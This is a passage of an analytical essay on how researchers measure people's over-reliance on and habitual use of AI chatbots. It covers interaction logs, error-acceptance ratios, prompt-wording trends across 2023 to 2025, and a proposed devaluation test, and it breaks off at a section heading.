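### From opening the email to sending the reply

In January, the analyst spends five minutes reading an angry email and drafting her own reply before turning to the chatbot. She then reads its answer for a minute, looks up the date of the late report and edits what she copies. In September, she pastes the email into the chatbot two seconds after opening it and sends the chatbot's reply ten seconds after it appears.

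These steps bear on her three decisions: whether to consult the chatbot, what to ask it and whether to accept the answer.

| Step | Decision it bears on | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time before the first prompt | Whether to consult, what to ask | She may have read the email earlier on her phone |
| An attempt made first | Whether to consult, what to ask | She may have tried in her head |
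| Reading time | Whether to accept | An expert reads fast, and a window can stay open during a phone call |
| Copying | Whether to accept | She may paste the text into a draft in order to check it there |
| Editing | Whether to accept | She may change the tone and leave a wrong date |
| Checking elsewhere | Whether to accept | She may ask a colleague, which leaves no trace |
| Acceptance | Whether to accept | The answer may be right |

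In the Google experiments, people came to spend less time trying to remember an answer before searching for it. The comparable measure for AI is the delay before the first prompt. Clicks reveal least about what people choose to ask, and the wording of the prompt is a better guide to that.

How much people edit an AI's drafts at work is easy to measure but hard to interpret. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes software that listens to a medical visit and drafts the note. Physicians left 14.9% of the notes untouched and changed a median of 9.0% of the words, but the average for each physician ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. Some who changed little may have been careless, but the kind of work also mattered, since the median was 8.3% in family practice and 34.4% in ear, nose and throat medicine. A small edit also doesn't necessarily mean a careless check,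 because changing a single word may correct the one dangerous mistake in a note.

### Five patterns in the logs

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, looked for traces of over-reliance in much finer detail. They recruited 77 people at two universities, with an average age of 22, and gave them three tasks to do with a chatbot:

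- ranking 15 items by their usefulness for surviving on the moon or in a desert
- summarising a 700-word article about sneezing
- planning a trip to Copenhagen, with details such as admission prices

The researchers had planted plausible errors in the chatbot's answers. The chatbot gave a wrong ranking, altered 11 facts from the article (for example, sneezing flushed out "cells" instead of "particulates") and supplied 20 false travel details. When participants challenged an error, the chatbot defended it.

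For the article and trip tasks, over-reliance was the share of planted errors that remained in a person's final work. For the ranking task, it was how much worse people did with the chatbot than without it.

A browser extension recorded mouse movements, clicks, scrolling, typing, copying, pasting, deletions and pauses of more than three seconds. After removing incomplete logs, the researchers had 62 logs for the ranking, 70 for the article and 60 for the trip. They cut each log into overlapping segments of 10 to 60 seconds. A neural network turned each segment into a short list of numbers, with similar lists for similar sequences of actions, and an algorithm used these lists to cluster the segments.

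This produced 154 clusters. In 54 of them, the over-reliance scores carried over to data the researchers had set aside for testing. Of those 54, 18 were associated with significantly high or low over-reliance and 36 with neither. The researchers then read typical sequences from the clusters, compared them with participants' own accounts and described five patterns. For most of these patterns, the paper gives two slightly different counts of the people involved.

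| Pattern | Task | High over-reliance | Low over-reliance | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wholesale copying | Trip | Copied and pasted 5–6 times a minute, often whole paragraphs | Did so 1–3 times, sometimes editing afterwards | 32 or 36 |
| Reading the task first | Article and trip | Pattern absent | Scrolled through the task page at the start, with pauses | 22 (article), 11 or 13 (trip) |
| Returning to the answer | Ranking | Switched pages 3–4 times in ten seconds, looking up each item | Read the answer, then ranked the items without going back | 24 or 25 |
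| Rough or fine editing | Article | Scrolled quickly to an obvious spot and moved a long block of text | Clicked into the text and changed particular words | 34 or 36 |
| Hesitating, then asking | Ranking | Paused, wrote and rewrote a question, then accepted the answer | Pattern absent | 9 |

The patterns depend heavily on the task. Participants entered the ranking by clicking, so they had nothing to paste, and the nearest equivalent to copying was returning to the chatbot's list for every item. Even that is ambiguous, because someone who had thought about the list and agreed with it would also have to look back at it unless they remembered the order of all 15 items. Reading first also means different things in different tasks. In the article task, it meant reading the only text that could be used to check the summary, whereas the page for the trip held little more than instructions. In programming,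 wholesale copying might reveal almost nothing, since a careful programmer can paste in a whole function and then test it.

Copying and over-reliance were also bound to correlate in the trip task, because the over-reliance score counted errors in the finished plan, and anyone who pasted a paragraph also pasted its errors. The researchers divided that count by all 20 planted errors, however many a person had seen, so someone who asked about only two museums could believe every answer and still get a low score.

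The abstract lists "skipping initial comprehension" as a behaviour of people with high over-reliance. But the researchers found that early reading never formed a cluster among those people, which is weaker evidence than seeing them skip it. The clusters may also rest on fewer independent observations than they seem to. Two neighbouring 50-second segments share 49 seconds, and every segment is assigned the person's score for the whole task, so one person's style can produce many nearly identical segments. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they have too little data to build a model that predicts over-reliance.

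The nine people who hesitated are the most interesting because they relied on a wrong answer after thinking about it, so their reliance was not tacit. One of them disagreed with the chatbot, discussed the reasons with it and reported that "it convinced me". The researchers suggest that such people sensed a problem but failed to check other sources, though the rules of the ranking task didn't allow other sources.

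The researchers told participants to use the chatbot, so the study can't show whether anyone consulted it out of habit. It only provides evidence about how participants used the answers.

### Wrong answers accepted, wrong answers shown

A simpler measure ignores the clicks and counts the errors that get through:

over-reliance ratio = wrong answers accepted ÷ wrong answers shown

The total number of answers a person accepts is a poor substitute for the ratio of wrong answers accepted to wrong answers seen. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), researchers made 70% of an AI's answers correct and reasoned that people should accept about 70% of them. But suppose two employees, Ana and Ben, each see 100 such answers and accept 70. Ana accepts the 70 correct ones, so her ratio is 0 ÷ 30 = 0. Ben ignores whether answers are right and accepts 49 correct ones and 21 wrong ones, so his ratio is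 21 ÷ 30 = 0.7. A third employee who rejects everything would also score 0, so researchers need to count the correct answers that people reject as well.

Shaw and Nave's experiments on "cognitive surrender" provide the figures for this ratio. Most of the 1,372 participants had access to a chatbot and, unlike Liu's participants, could decide whether to consult it, so the results are also evidence about that decision. In the first experiment, people with access opened the chatbot on slightly more than half of the problems. When they opened it, they followed its answer 79.8% of the time if it was wrong, a ratio of 0.80, and 92.7% of the time if it was right.

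The ratio of 0.80 makes the chatbot look more harmful than it was. Its wrong answers were tempting ones that many people give unaided, and people working alone got 54.2% of the problems wrong. With a chatbot set to be wrong, they got 68.5% wrong, which is 14.3 percentage points more. If the chatbot affected only the 52.8% of problems on which people consulted it, it turned a right answer into a wrong one in a net 27% of those consultations (14.3 ÷ 52.8). In most of the other consultations where people followed its answer, they would probably have been wrong anyway. Over-reliance is therefore 0.80 if it means accepting wrong output, but closer to 0.27 if it means using AI where the person would have done better alone.

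The second experiment gave some people only 30 seconds per problem. They consulted the chatbot about as often as people without a limit (49.9% against 53.9%) and followed its wrong answers about as often (72.3% against 74.6%), but they corrected them much less often. Across all three experiments, people who had consulted a wrong chatbot rejected its answer and found the right one 19.7% of the time, but under time pressure they did so only 6.2% of the time. The experimenters counted running out of time as a wrong answer, which may explain part of the drop. Shaw and Nave conclude that time pressure increased surrender, but they compared surrender with successful correction, so the result could reflect the fall in corrections alone.

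In the third experiment, some people earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the control group, which lowers the ratio from 0.80 to 0.58. They also followed the AI's correct answers slightly more often, so they were more discerning, not just more suspicious. Since the same people got both the money and the feedback, the experiment can't show which one helped.

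The ratio suits groups better than individuals. Each participant had the chatbot for at most seven problems. It gave a wrong answer on about half of them, and participants consulted it on about half of those. Each person therefore saw fewer than two wrong answers on average, so most individual ratios could only be 0, 0.5 or 1.

### High from the start

Both studies observed people in a single session, so they show uncritical acceptance but not whether repetition increases it. Shaw and Nave call their results a "snapshot" and ask whether trust grows or shrinks with experience.

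An experiment with repeated conversations suggests that reliance need not grow. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss five reasoning questions in a row with a chatbot that was usually right, usually wrong or right half the time. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the usually right chatbot persuaded them 67% of the time and the usually wrong one 21%. Without that feedback, the usually wrong chatbot still persuaded them 48% of the time, and the usually right one did no better. Reliance was high in the first conversations and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes.

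If this holds outside the laboratory, the analyst's story may be unusual. Many people may accept too much from the beginning and keep doing so because nobody tells them when an answer was wrong. Repetition would then preserve uncritical acceptance rather than create it. Five conversations are too few to tell, and the participants had not started out careful.

In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, Møller, Pierri and colleagues (2026) recorded checking directly. Their 917 participants answered questions about short YouTube videos in three rounds, and some could ask an AI instead of watching. For one group, the AI was helpful for two rounds and gave wrong answers in the third. In the third round, accuracy fell to about 20% when people had not watched the part of the video with the answer. When they had watched it, accuracy was only 5 to 9 percentage points lower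 than among people without AI. Confidence stayed at about 4.5 out of 5, so asking people how sure they felt would not have exposed the problem.

The researchers also logged the order of events, so they could tell who watched the video after asking the AI and who only asked. Watching the video after asking is a better sign of checking than total time on the page. However, participants chose whether to watch, and those who did may have been more careful in other ways.

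### The same people over weeks and months

In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), one of a few studies to follow the same users for longer, researchers analysed people's conversations with an AI over a month. The share of conversational behaviour they classed as agreeing with the AI rose from 23.0% to 28.5%, while independent thinking stayed at around 7%. They took this as a sign of growing reliance. They also described questioning of the AI as declining, but it rose from 12.8% to 17.7% and then fell to 15.6%, which was still higher than at the start. Agreeing with a correct answer is not over-reliance, and people had more to agree with because the AI offered more of its own reasoning as the weeks passed.

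Programmers leave the longest records. In *Evolving with AI* (2026), Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues compared two years of logs from 400 developers who came to use an AI assistant regularly and 400 who never used it. AI users' deletions rose by about 102 each month, compared with 7.6 for non-users, and their pastes from outside the program rose by about 1, compared with 0.4. The extra deletions could mean that AI users were carefully correcting the AI's code, or accepting poor code and throwing it away later. They were also typing much more, which leaves more to delete. In a separate survey of 62 developers, half said that AI had not changed how often they edited their code. Because the survey and the logs covered different people, they can't show that anyone misjudged their own behaviour.

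*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers for 28 months at a software company that had told its engineers to double their output with AI. Each reviewer came to handle about twice as many proposed code changes, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. A silent approval could come from a glance like the analyst's ten-second one, or from a careful reading that found nothing wrong. The share of changes that the company later had to undo didn't rise. Automated reviewers had also taken over much of the checking, and the heavier workload gave human reviewers a reason to be brief that had nothing to do with habit.

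Doctors' records provide no clearer evidence of habit. *Implementation outcomes of AI documentation support in routine clinical practice* reports that physicians' average number of revisions fell from 1.36 to 1.26 after they got AI help with writing, but this change did not differ significantly from the change in a control group. Even a larger fall could have come from better drafts rather than less checking.

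Students' use of AI doesn't always grow over time. In a small class described in *Characterizing Students' LLM Usage Behaviors and Their Association with Learning* (2026), some of the heaviest users relied on AI all term, and two others moved into heavier use partway through, while lighter users tended to use it early on. Students in *Teaching Astronomy with Large Language Models* (2025) reported using AI less as the semester went on, and asking it about specific concepts instead of for complete solutions. In *LLM Chatbots in High School Programming* (2025), use dropped after the first three weeks, once the novelty had worn off.

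Comparisons between successive classes can't replace this kind of study. *Changes in Coding Behavior and Performance Since the Introduction of LLMs* (2026) found that the total amount of code students changed between submissions grew almost tenfold from autumn 2022 to spring 2025. This increase is consistent with more copying from chatbots, but the students were different each term, so it doesn't show that any individual's behaviour changed with practice.

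### What a longer study would record

To find out whether acceptance becomes less critical with repetition, researchers could follow 200 office workers for three months after they first get an AI tool for answering email. For every message, the software would record:

- the seconds between opening the email and sending the first prompt
- any words the person had already written
- how long the reply was on screen, relative to its length
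- how much of it the person pasted and changed, with facts counted separately from style
- whether the person opened a file or website that could confirm it
- whether the person sent it

Every two weeks, the researchers would plant two errors in each person's replies, equally hard to spot each time, and hold back any email that still contained one. The 400 wrong answers per fortnight would be enough to detect a rise in the group's ratio from 0.5 to 0.6, though not a change in any one person. The researchers would need to keep the same version of the AI throughout, since people might reasonably check less as a tool improves. Half the workers could start six weeks later, so that the researchers could compare experienced users with new ones in the same week and under the same workload.

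If the delay before the first prompt shrank while the ratio stayed the same, people might be forming a habit of opening the tool without getting worse at judging its answers. If both changed, there would be much stronger evidence for the worry about repetition. A ratio that was high in the first two weeks and stayed high would match what Jones and colleagues found.

The researchers could not tell participants about the planted errors during the study, because such feedback makes people more careful. They would have to ask at the start for consent to some deception about the tool, then explain the errors at the end.

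## What the wording of prompts reveals

The wording of a prompt can show what someone wanted from an AI, which clicks mostly can't. Researchers have already collected millions of prompts, so looking for signs of habit in their wording would take little work.

### Two prompts for the same complaint

Suppose a client complains to the analyst in January about a late report, and in September about another. In January the analyst pastes two unfinished drafts into the chatbot and writes, "My client is angry that her report was two weeks late. Both of these openings sound defensive. Could you please explain why, and how I can apologise without offering a refund?" In September she pastes in the client's email and types "write a polite reply".

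Her September prompt is shorter and has no "please". She asks for a finished answer instead of an explanation and doesn't include an attempt of her own. She typed the same four words for every other client that week. If she had only pasted in the email, she wouldn't have stated the task at all. Some users also say outright that they need the AI, with remarks such as "I can't send anything now without checking with you".

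Of these seven candidate signs of habit, only the last is directly about needing the AI. The other six concern how a person asks, and they cannot show whether she decided to ask. A log of prompts does not include the emails she answered by herself, so a terse prompt from someone who has just answered forty emails alone looks the same as one from someone who never answers any without the AI.

### Shared prompts from 2023 and 2025

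The linguists Šekrst and Karlić (2026) had noticed that their own prompts were getting terser. In *How to Do Things with Prompts*, they tested whether the same was true of other people's, using 1,000 English prompts written to ChatGPT in 2023 and 1,000 written in 2025, all from conversations that users had made public with the "share" button. AI models labelled the prompts, and the two linguists checked every label.

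One label recorded whether the prompt named the action the user wanted. "Translate the text below" names it, but pasted song lyrics alone do not. Another label recorded whether the request was direct, meaning a plain command or a question asking for information. "I need this translated" and "to English" are both indirect. The last label recorded polite or sociable wording, such as "please", "could you" or "hello".

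| Feature | 2023 | 2025 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task unstated, as a share of requests to do a task | 37.1% | 52.0% | +14.9 |
| The same, in opening messages only | 32.4% | 44.6% | +12.2 |
| Indirect, as a share of all requests | 34.3% | 41.7% | +7.4 |
| Fragment or pasted material alone, as a share of all requests | 8.2% | 16.7% | +8.5 |
| Polite wording, as a share of all requests | 16.2% | 10.9% | −5.3 |

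The biggest change was in requests that didn't state the task. Some of it came from follow-up messages such as "try again", which depend on an earlier message and were more common in the 2025 sample. But the change was nearly as large among opening messages. Fragments and material pasted without instructions doubled, though five in six requests in 2025 still took some other form.

Šekrst and Karlić did not measure how often two people would have agreed if they had labelled the prompts independently. They were also checking labels that an AI had already filled in, and people doing that kind of task tend to accept labels they should correct. An error rate of a few per cent would hardly affect the 14.9-point shift, but it could matter for the smaller shifts.

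Šekrst and Karlić suggest that users have "updated their model" of how much the system can work out for itself. That would mean individual users changed, but the two samples contain different people. ChatGPT had many more users in 2025 than in 2023, and Šekrst and Karlić acknowledge that they can't separate a change in users' behaviour from a change in who the users are.

The samples also contain only what people chose to share. Someone might share a conversation because it was funny or unusually useful, but hardly anyone would share a reply confirming a meeting. The most routine consultations, where habit is most likely, are therefore probably the rarest in the data. Selection can even reverse the result. Šekrst and Karlić found the opposite trends in a preliminary sample of prompts from Reddit forums where people discuss how to write them.

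### How quickly phrasing settles

To find out whether people's wording changes, researchers have to follow the same people over time. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) did this in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, using WildChat, a public collection of conversations from people who got free access to OpenAI's models in return for sharing their logs. They analysed the opening prompts of 139,535 sessions by 7,955 users between April 2023 and May 2024.

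Comparing whole prompts would mostly show differences between tasks, such as writing song lyrics and writing computer code. Zhu and colleagues therefore used a version of the data that splits each prompt into parts: the task, any background material, any role the user gives the AI ("write as a college student"), and the remaining words, which phrase the request and could go with almost any task. In "Please write a Python program", for example, the remaining word is "please".

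One user's seven sessions illustrate the method. The first two prompts included "please" and the third began "i need". From the fourth on, the user simply stated the task, whether lyrics, a story or an explanation of an article. In the last three sessions, the user also repeated an instruction to use simple words and keep to a set length. Anyone reading these prompts in order would probably say that a routine was forming.

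The same pattern appeared on average among the 2,032 most persistent users. Zhu and colleagues counted a new kind of task or phrasing whenever a prompt differed enough from all of that person's earlier ones. After n sessions, the totals closely followed two formulas:

kinds of task ≈ 0.645n + 0.898

kinds of phrasing ≈ 1.004 ln(n + 0.768) + 0.450

After 5 sessions, these give about four kinds of task and two kinds of phrasing. After 20 sessions, they give about 14 kinds of task and 3.5 kinds of phrasing. People kept bringing new tasks but soon rarely phrased their requests in new ways.

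The order of the sessions is better evidence than the flattening curve that people's phrasing settled. Neighbouring sessions became more alike in phrasing as people went on, and this trend almost disappeared when the researchers shuffled each person's sessions. The curve would also flatten for someone who had always chosen at random among the same four phrasings, because they would produce new ones quickly at first and then run out.

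However, people did not converge on the same phrasing. The average difference between users stayed larger than the differences within one person's prompts, and it did not shrink with experience. A prompt length that is terse for one person may be normal for another, so no single word-count threshold could identify habitual users.

### Old words coming back

Zhu and colleagues also checked whether words from a person's first five sessions reappeared in later ones. "Please" appeared in 29% of the later prompts of people who had used it early, and in 2.5% of those of people who had not. Across 13 common words and phrases, people who had used an expression early were between 5.7 and 49.4 times as likely to use it later as people who had not. For the letter "b", which the researchers included as a comparison, the ratio was only 2.2.

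Zhu and colleagues interpret this association as priming, meaning that early prompts shape later ones. A simpler explanation is that polite people say "please" in their first week and in their tenth. They tried to rule this out with a statistical model that gave each user a personal baseline for each word, and the association remained strong. But each person has only one set of first sessions, so the model can't properly separate the effect of an early "please" from the manners that produced it. They accept that their data don't support causal claims, and that they can't tell whether users consciously chose efficiency or failed to find something better.

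Even if early prompts do shape later ones, they shape how a person asks. That would be a habit of execution. Someone who starts every letter with "I hope this finds you well" may still think carefully about whom to write to, and someone who words prompts out of habit may likewise still think carefully about whether to consult an AI.

### What happened when a new model arrived

In October 2023, WildChat's users gained access to the newer GPT-4 alongside GPT-3.5. Among 246 people who used both, a user's last few prompts to GPT-3.5 were typically phrased very similarly. Their first few prompts to GPT-4 differed from those prompts about as much as a newcomer's early prompts differ from one another. Zhu and colleagues describe this as a return to exploration.

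Psychologists would expect something like it if phrasing had become a habit, because a habit depends on its cue and a changed context can disrupt it. But the context barely changed. The new model had a separate entrance but an identical page, so if the empty text box was the cue, the old phrasing should have carried over. Perhaps the model's name was part of the cue, or perhaps people expected more of GPT-4 and rethought how to address it.

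The comparison also measures the distance between old prompts and new ones, not the variety among the new ones. Someone who replaced one fixed template with another would score as high as someone who tried five different approaches. People chose when to switch, so some may have opened GPT-4 because an unusual task needed different wording. To show exploration, the researchers would have to find that prompts to GPT-4 varied a lot at first and then became consistent again.

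### A population can change when nobody does

Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) directly compared change in individuals with change in the population. They followed 11,905 users of Bing Copilot, a Microsoft chatbot, from April to September 2024, identifying them by account logins and browser cookies. They left out anyone who had used the chatbot in the previous three months, so most of those who remained were probably new to it. They also sampled about 1,000 conversations from each day's traffic to represent the population.

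Sentence length served as a rough measure of complexity. Individuals' sentences grew 6% to 10% longer over the time they used the chatbot. The changes across the whole user population were about three times as large, and the differences between light and heavy users were about ten times as large. Most of the population's change came from new users, who behaved differently from earlier users from the start.

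In one case, the number of messages per conversation, the trends went in opposite directions. It rose in the general traffic but fell among people who used the chatbot on 11 to 25 days. Someone who saw only the general traffic would have concluded that people were learning to have longer conversations.

A trend in the population therefore need not be a shift in anyone. The 14.9-point change in ChatGPT prompts could have come about in the same way. Suppose that everyone who used ChatGPT in 2023 went on leaving the task unstated 37% of the time, and that by 2025 these people wrote a quarter of the shared prompts. If newcomers left it unstated 57% of the time, the overall figure would be

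0.25 × 37% + 0.75 × 57% = 52%

which matches the 2025 sample without anyone having changed. The share of a quarter is invented, but the newcomers would not have to be very unusual. The opposite error is possible too. A flat average can hide people who become terser and others who become wordier, as Hicke and Tomlinson point out about their own results.

Data on heavy Copilot users also cast doubt on the idea that habitual users write less. People who used Copilot on more days wrote longer sentences than occasional users, starting with their first conversations. Heavy use isn't the same as habit, and heavy users had more professional tasks, which may need longer explanations. Still, if repeated use made people terser, the most frequent users should not have written the longest sentences.

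Hicke and Tomlinson conclude that user habits are "sticky", but they observed only that people's behaviour was stable, not that it was automatic.

They also compared Copilot with WildChat and warned that WildChat is a poor guide to typical users. Even its occasional users resemble Copilot's heaviest ones, and much of its later data consists of near-identical prompts that look automated. WildChat also identifies people only by a scrambled version of their internet address, so a family sharing one connection may count as one user, and a commuter with a phone and a laptop may count as two.

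Automated traffic could distort the finding that phrasing settles quickly, because a program that sends the same template a hundred times looks like a person with a rigid habit. The worst of this traffic came after the period that Zhu and colleagues studied, and Hicke and Tomlinson found that removing templated prompts barely affected the trends in their own study. Phrasing probably does settle, but how quickly it does so among ordinary users is uncertain.

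### When users say they rely on it

Instead of inferring reliance from style, researchers can look for what people say about it. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used AI classifiers to rate about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Their main subject was whether conversations might distort people's beliefs, values or actions, but they also rated "reliance and dependency" at four levels:

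- none: the person uses the AI as one tool among many and manages normally without it
- mild: she checks with it habitually or turns to it before trying alone, but still copes
- moderate: she has difficulty without it and is distressed when it is unavailable
- severe: she says that she can't function without it

The classifier's instructions include an example of mild reliance that resembles the analyst's case. A user asks for help drafting an email to a landlord and says, "I always run my important emails by you now before sending."

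According to Anthropic, about 1 conversation in 150 showed mild reliance, 1 in 450 to 500 moderate and 1 in 2,500 severe. That makes roughly 1 in 110 altogether.

The instructions tell the classifier not to infer too much from writing style, politeness or heavy usage, and state that "Extensive use does not equal dependency". The test is what happens when the AI is unavailable. This rule is sensible for measuring dependence, but it excludes most of the signs that distinguish the analyst's two prompts. "Write a polite reply" would score "none", no matter how many times she had sent it.

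The rule is harder to apply to habit because the instructions conflict. One part counts habitual checking as mild reliance even if the person copes without the AI, but another requires a score of "none" for anyone who can function normally, whatever their pattern of use. Both apply to the analyst, who could write her own emails if she had to.

The prevalence figures can't show how common habitual use is. They count conversations in which people revealed their reliance, so they miss people who consult an AI without noticing. They also count conversations instead of people, and the classifier rated each conversation separately, so it couldn't detect that a user had sent the same prompt every day for a month. Before the detailed rating, a simpler filter removed 93% of conversations, including purely technical ones. It would probably have removed those of a programmer who pastes in every error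 message before reading it.

The ratings are approximate. In a test on 50 conversations, covering reliance and six other scales, the classifier chose the same level as a human 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. Coming within one level is easy on a four-level scale, because a classifier that always answered "mild" would do so unless the right answer was "severe".

### Skill, or a better model

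The main objection to treating short prompts as a sign of habit is that a good user of a good model should write them too. In 2023, a person who pasted in an email without instructions might have got back a summary she didn't want. If a later model reliably drafts the reply she wants, she may consciously leave out the instructions to save effort. Experience also shortens prompts. A translator who has found that "to German" works as well as three careful sentences will type just that, even when she has thought hard about whether to ask at all.

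People can send long prompts without much thought, too. A job applicant may paste in a 300-word prompt from a website that assigns the AI a role and sets five formatting rules, without reading it through. He would look far more deliberate than the translator if judged by the length and explicitness of his prompt.

Complete chat histories suggest that at least some variation in wording is purposeful. In *Learning to Live with AI*, Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 36 American undergraduates export everything they had ever written to ChatGPT, a total of 10,536 messages, so that the sample wouldn't be limited to their best conversations. They conclude that students adapted how they asked to what they needed, for example by treating ChatGPT as a workhorse for one assignment and as a partner in planning their study for another. Zhu and colleagues also found that people phrased requests differently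 for different kinds of task, most of all when they wanted emotional support.

The objection doesn't affect all seven signs equally.

| Sign | Explanation other than habit | Value as evidence of habit |
|---|---|---|
| Short or fragmentary request | The task is simple, or the user knows what the model can infer | Weak, unless the prompts stay short when the task gets harder |
| Unstated task | The earlier conversation or the pasted text makes it obvious | Weak, unless the user accepts whatever comes back |
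| No polite wording | The user sees no reason to be polite to software | None |
| Reused template | The user wrote a good prompt once and kept it | Fair, if she uses it where it doesn't fit |
| Request for an answer only | The user needs the answer and nothing else | Weak |
| No sign of an attempt | The user tried in her head or on paper | Weak, though an attempt in the prompt is good evidence of thought |
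| Stated need | The user is exaggerating | Good, but rare |

Politeness in a prompt may even suggest habit rather than deliberation. Most people say "please" without thinking, so typing it to a chatbot is more likely to be automatic than leaving it out. Someone who leaves it out may have first considered that there is nobody to offend.

Asking an AI only for the answer is a poor sign of habit because how people ask depends so much on their goal. A tenant who needs to know the legal notice period by noon doesn't need an explanation of housing law. Whether people who ask this way later do worse without AI is a separate question about skill.

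The misfitting template is the most useful of the seven, because skill can't easily explain it. Suppose a client writes, "All sorted, thanks, no need to reply", and the analyst pastes this in with the prompt "write a polite reply". A skilled user would save effort by not asking. The programmer who pastes an error message that plainly names the missing file makes the same kind of mistake. In both cases the pasted text shows that the help was unnecessary, so a researcher reading the log wouldn't have to guess what the person was thinking.

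One such prompt may be a slip made in a hurry, so a rate is more informative. If the analyst asked for replies to emails that needed none in 2% of her prompts in February and 15% in September, her consultations would have become less sensitive to need, unless clients were simply sending more of these emails. To rule that out, the researcher would need her inbox as well as her chatbot log, to see how many of these emails she received and how many she left alone.

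## Telling a habit from a sensible routine

Suppose a firm gives its staff a chatbot and finds a year later that they consult it twice as often as they did at first, accept its answers within seconds and type four-word prompts. Each of these changes could be a sign of habit, but staff who had learned that the chatbot was good would behave the same way.

*Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese company Alibaba. Staff could use an AI's suggested replies in full, in part or not at all. As the experiment went on, they used more and more suggestions in full, while partial use stayed about level. 6.2% of staff used the AI in every chat. Staff may have stopped reading the suggestions, or they may have learned which ones needed no changes. Newer staff and those with lower customer ratings used the AI most. They presumably had the most to gain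 from it, which slightly supports the second explanation.

*Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) similarly reports that, among people writing stories, those with more experience of AI stuck more closely to its suggestions. The paper links this to greater trust, but habit would also produce it. In the same experiments, people adopted somewhat less AI text under one reward scheme than under another, so at least some were still responding to what the text was worth to them.

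### Five other explanations

Besides habit, at least five things can make a person consult AI more often.

- **Learning.** She has found out what the AI does well.
- **Harder work.** She has more tasks that call for help.
- **Better models.** The AI now succeeds where it used to fail.
- **Workplace pressure.** Her employer or colleagues expect her to use it.
- **Changed defaults.** Her software now consults the AI unless she stops it.

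These explanations differ in where use should rise and in what should bring it down again.

| Explanation | Where and when use rises | What should reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | On tasks where she has seen AI help | Evidence that it no longer helps |
| Harder work | In total, but not for any one kind of task | An easier workload |
| Better models | Soon after a release, on tasks the new model does better | Going back to the old model |
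| Workplace pressure | On work her employer can see, but not at home | The end of the pressure |
| Changed defaults | On the day the software changes, in that program only | Changing the setting back |
| Habit | Gradually, wherever the cue appears, even where AI is no help | A change of cue, or having to decide each time |

A firm should first check whether individuals have changed their behaviour, since each Copilot user's behaviour was fairly stable and most of the change across all users came from newcomers.

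People may rely on AI more because the models have improved. The research organisation METR (2026) pays experienced programmers to do their tasks and randomly decides which ones they can use AI for. In early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI. In a second experiment, which began that August, ten of the same programmers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers in the second experiment said they were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting work that would take him 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Another compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after becoming "more used to taking an Uber". This may reflect habit or a sensible preference for the faster option. METR thinks the programmers held back tasks mainly because they expected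 more benefit from AI than before, and that a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably contributed.

A sensible routine can also become a habit. A person who learns that a chatbot is good uses it repeatedly, and habits form through rewarded repetition. Evidence that she started for a good reason therefore doesn't show that she still decides each time.

### When it makes sense to stop deciding

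Deciding whether to ask an AI sometimes takes more time than it saves. Suppose the analyst needs 4 seconds to judge whether a client's email calls for help, and a needless consultation wastes 10 seconds. If half her emails need no help, pasting in every email wastes an average of 5 seconds per email, so judging each one first is slightly faster. If only a fifth need no help, the average waste falls to 2 seconds, and it is faster to paste in every email without judging it.

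In general, always asking is the better policy when

share of tasks where AI is no help × time wasted on each < time needed to decide

As AI improves, the share on the left of the formula falls, so for more kinds of task it becomes sensible to consult AI without deciding each time. But the formula leaves out mistakes. If one needless reply in fifty contains a wrong date that the analyst spends an hour apologizing for, each needless reply wastes another 72 seconds on average, and she should go back to deciding each time.

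A person with a sensible routine and a person with a habit may behave identically for months. Their behavior should differ once the routine stops making sense, because someone who adopted a rule for a reason can drop it when the reason no longer applies, while a habit tends to continue, at least for a while.

### A worked devaluation test

A researcher can adapt the devaluation test to AI by comparing how often someone consults an AI on tasks where it helps and on tasks where it doesn't. The figures below are invented for illustration.

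Mira and Paul are accountants, and a chatbot helps with half of the tasks each of them does. In January, each consults it on 90% of those tasks and 10% of the others, a gap of 80 percentage points and an overall rate of 50%.

| | AI helps | AI doesn't help | Gap | Share of tasks where AI helps | Total use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both, January | 90% | 10% | 80 points | 50% | 50% |
| Mira, September | 95% | 70% | 25 points | 50% | 82.5% |
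| Paul, September | 90% | 10% | 80 points | 80% | 74% |

By September Mira's gap has shrunk to 25 points because she now consults the chatbot on most of the tasks where it is useless, which suggests a habit. Paul still consults it on 90% of the tasks where it helps and 10% of the tasks where it doesn't. But he has taken on more complicated clients, so the chatbot now helps with 80% of his tasks, and his total use is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10% = 74%. A manager who saw only their total use would worry about both of them.

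Fifty tasks of each kind in each period would be enough for the test. Mira's gap would then have shrunk by 55 points, give or take about 18, so chance alone would be an unlikely explanation.

A smaller gap still doesn't prove habit. Mira's employer may have told her to use the chatbot for everything, or she may have adopted a rule to save herself the trouble of deciding. To rule out the employer's instruction, the researcher could look at tasks the employer can't see. To test whether she has her own rule, the researcher could make needless consultations more inconvenient, perhaps by delaying every answer by a minute, and tell Mira about the delay. If she was following a rule, she should go back to deciding which tasks need the chatbot.

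The researcher also has to establish which tasks AI helps with, and shouldn't rely on Mira's own judgment for this. METR warns that programmers' estimates of how much AI speeds them up can be quite unreliable. The researcher could instead withhold the chatbot from a random selection of tasks and compare the results. If Mira wrongly believes that the chatbot saves her time on bank reconciliations, she may still be making a decision to use it, but one based on bad information. The researcher should therefore show her the comparison first and count only the needless consultations that come afterwards.

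### Whether people respond to failures

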